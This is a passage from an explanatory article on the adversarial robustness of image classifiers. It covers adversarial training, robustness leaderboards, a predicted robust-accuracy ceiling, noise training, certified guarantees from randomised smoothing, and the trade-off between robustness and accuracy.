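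Lunk and colleagues also trained networks on a two-dimensional task where many boundaries were equally accurate. Ordinary training gave a wavy boundary that fitted individual training points, while adversarial training gave a shorter and straighter one. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but Paiton and colleagues observed that adversarial training also flattened the boundary in those networks and moved it away from photographs.

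Adversarial training has side effects. In tests by Ford and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had higher average accuracy than an ordinary one across many kinds of corruption (80.9% against 76.3%), but much lower accuracy on images with severely reduced contrast (55.3% against 85.7%). Salvatore and colleagues generated images that the most robust networks label with confidence, and found that even these networks remain far from matching human perception.

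### Where robust accuracy stands

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from RobustBench with networks that had no adversarial training. The table shows the most robust network for each task. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Task and attacker's limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
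| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

All four leading networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already robust network. The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 is 28 points above the 47% that adversarial training achieved in the 2018 tests by Athalye and colleagues. An attacker can still make the leading network misclassify about a quarter of the test images. The leaderboard has no network newer than 2024, so we can't tell from it whether more recent methods do better.

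Another approach is to use more computation when the model answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that take both images and text. Extra computation made a model more robust if it had been adversarially trained throughout, but gave little benefit to one with only light adversarial training of its image component. Less robust models did benefit when the perturbations were small. The proposed explanation is that extra computation helps when the attacked input is close enough to what the model saw in training. If so, extra computation complements adversarial training but cannot replace it.

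### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, then fitted a formula to the results. If the artificial images were as good as real ones, the loss would be

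L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, this predicts a ceiling of about 90%.

Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, set a record at the time with 73.71% robust accuracy. Training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance on this test would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 running for some 3,000 years.

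To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. On average, they got about 64% right. If they also got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using these answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning the original object was no longer recognisable. The network and most of the people gave the same wrong label to 39% of the invalid images.

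Researchers usually assume that changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 doesn't change an image's correct label. On images as small as CIFAR-10's, this assumption seems to fail for about 7% of the test set when the attack targets a robust network. Excluding the images for which it fails raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score may be partly luck. Only three people took part in the study, and they also mislabelled some of the unaltered pictures. The attack targeted one network, so attacking a different one would produce different images and perhaps a different human score. The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the networks the team trained.

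Later work has not tested the 90% ceiling. The current record is only 1.6 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the figure without new evidence.

### Does training on noise help?

Adding random noise to the training images takes much less computation than attacking them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. But noise moves the boundary inefficiently. Noise with a standard deviation of σ per value moves an image only about σ towards a flat boundary. Once the boundary is 4σ away, only about one noisy copy in 30,000 crosses it, so training does very little to push it farther.

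Keeping the boundary 1.74 away, where an attacker limited to 8/255 can't reach it, would require noise with a σ of about 0.4, which makes such small pictures hard to recognise. Adversarial training, by contrast, keeps pushing the boundary away as long as the attack can find an error within the limit.

Two groups who tried noise training reached opposite conclusions. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest errors farther away, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly reduced vulnerability and caused a large loss of accuracy. Their experiments differed in several ways:

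| | Ford and colleagues | Sutton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | All ten CIFAR-10 classes; ImageNet | Pairs of CIFAR-10 classes |
| Networks | Large standard designs | A small eight-layer design |
| Noise per value (σ) | Anywhere from 0 to a maximum, such as 0.1 or 0.4 | Always close to 0.06, 0.29 or 0.58 |
| Attack | Many gradient steps | One gradient direction |
| Main measure | Distance to the nearest error found | Share of images fooled within a length of 5 |

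Sutton and colleagues report results for nine pairs of classes. Averaged over these, the figures for one of their two kinds of noise are:

| Noise per value in training | Test accuracy | Correct images that the attack could fool | Average length of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.06 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 0.51 |
| 0.29 | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.87 |
| 0.58 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 0.99 |

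The findings on accuracy largely agree. Light noise lowered the accuracy of Sutton's networks by less than a point, and only heavier noise lowered it seriously. Ford's CIFAR-10 network also lost accuracy when the noise went up to 0.4, scoring 78.9% on images with very light fog, compared with 94.9% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the same noise lowered clean accuracy only from 75.9% to 74.2%, perhaps because objects in larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise.

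The choice of measure explains part of the disagreement about vulnerability. An attack of length 5 is more than five times as long as the average successful attack, so noise training could double the distance to the boundary while barely changing the share of images fooled at that length.

That does not explain why light noise made successful attacks shorter. The most likely reason is that the attack uses a single gradient and so often misses the nearest error. If light noise made the loss smoother, the gradient would be a better guide, and the attack would find errors it had missed. The rise in the share of images fooled, from 90.0% to 95.5%, fits this explanation. A many-step attack on the same networks would test it. Until someone runs one, Ford's distances are the better evidence, and they support a modest benefit from noise training.

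### From accuracy in noise to a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, which returns the most common label among many noisy copies of an image, adds noise when the network is in use as well as during training. Suppose that a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that label, and that p is more than one half. Then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. This is the formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with p in place of 1 − μ. For an ordinary network it is only an estimate, but for the smoothed classifier it is a guaranteed minimum whatever shape the network's own boundary has, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The argument has four steps:

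1. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r.
2. Of all the regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses most from this move is a half-space, with the cloud moving straight towards its edge.
3. The half-space's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. This is still more than one half if r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so the most common label stays the same.

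For example, if σ = 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies are labelled "frog", then R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. No attack shorter than that can change the answer, even one nobody has invented yet. The guarantee is weaker against an attacker who can change every value, because a length of 0.58 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by only 2.7 steps out of 255.

The guarantee has other limits. It means that the label will stay the same, which helps only if the label is right. Also, p is unknown, and sampling can only give a lower bound on it. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 95% confident that p is above 0.9997, so R is at least 0.86. With a million such copies, the lower bound on R rises only to about 1.13.

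Increasing σ also makes the images harder to label. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several fixed noise levels and tested each at its own level. The last column below gives the highest error rate on an image's noisy copies at which smoothing can still guarantee a radius of 0.5:

| Noise per value (σ) | Average accuracy on noisy test images | Highest error rate for R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
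| 0.075 | 90.4% | 1 in 76 billion |
| 0.15 | 77.5% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 1 in 44 |

With light noise, the network is fairly accurate, but to guarantee a useful radius it would have to label an image's noisy copies almost perfectly. Checking this would take billions of copies. Heavier noise makes the required accuracy realistic, but the network gets many more images wrong. All three networks labelled at least 99% of their noisy training images correctly, so they could fit noisy images but generalised poorly to new ones. More training data might therefore help.

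### Rejecting inputs and limiting access

A detector lets a system reject inputs that look adversarial, but it doesn't change the classifier's decision boundaries, and attackers who know about the detector can usually evade it.

Using a second network to check a classifier's answers also causes false alarms. Suppose that a million images include 100 attacks that have fooled the classifier. The second network that Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained would reject about 43 of the attacks at the 8/255 limit, along with about 50,000 clean images. That many false alarms may be acceptable for loan applications, which a person can review, but a moving car has to act on its camera images immediately.

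Operators can also hide the weights or limit the number of queries. An attacker limited to 1,000 random tries has a 0.1% chance of finding a one-in-a-million error, but someone who opens 1,000 accounts gets a million tries and a 63% chance. Attackers can also prepare examples on their own network. In Nakkiran's test, about half of the standard adversarial examples produced the intended label on a newly trained network. If each example had an independent 50% chance of working, at least one of five would work about 97% of the time.

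Hiding the weights, limiting access and using a detector reduce exploitation, but they don't remove any errors. Hiding the weights stops helping if they leak, whereas adversarial training still helps when attackers have them. Limiting access doesn't help an honest user whose camera happens to take an image the network misclassifies. A detector can help that user, but only if it catches natural errors as well as attacks.

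### Must robustness cost accuracy?

The earlier example with a robust feature x₁ and a fragile feature x₂ shows how data can force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The most accurate score, x₁ + 40x₂, is right 98.7% of the time, but only 9.0% of the time when an attacker can move the input by 0.2. Against this attacker, the best linear score is about x₁ + 0.57x₂. It is right 79.6% of the time under attack, but only 85.5% of the time without an attack.

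The conflict depends on how far the attacker can move the input. If the limit is 0.01, the score x₁ + 40x₂ is still right 98.0% of the time. This agrees with Lunk and colleagues' theorem, in which the loss of accuracy disappears as the limit shrinks to zero.

Bunzel compared the accuracy of robust networks on unaltered images with that of ordinary networks of the same or a related design. On CIFAR-10, robust networks for the 8/255 limit were on average 7.6 points less accurate. For the smaller Euclidean limit of 0.5, the gap was 3.5 points. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Robust networks trail the best ordinary networks by more, but those gaps also reflect differences in design and training data.

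Only two of the robust networks were more accurate than their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points. Neither proves that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network was compared with a related design, because nobody had published a result for the same design with ordinary training. For the ImageNet network, Bunzel used the baseline accuracy from the original training recipes, and newer recipes give better results.

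There is better evidence that part of the cost is avoidable. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Among three networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, the ones with higher robust accuracy also had higher clean accuracy:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, same computation as the previous record | 71.59% | 93.11% |
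| Artificial images only | 71.7% | 93.27% |
| Largest network, most data | 73.71% | 93.68% |

These results suggest that current networks are short of data, computation and good training methods, and that improving any of these can raise both accuracy and robustness. Human vision is also evidence that robustness does not require a large loss of accuracy, at least for changes too small to alter what people see.

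The standard robustness test also creates a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It assumes that altered inputs keep their original label, so even a classifier that labels every possible input correctly counts as vulnerable near the point where the true label changes. To score perfectly there, it would have to mislabel some inputs. Bunzel cites work by Pang and others (2022) arguing that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' proposal to leave invalid images out of the test addresses the same problem.
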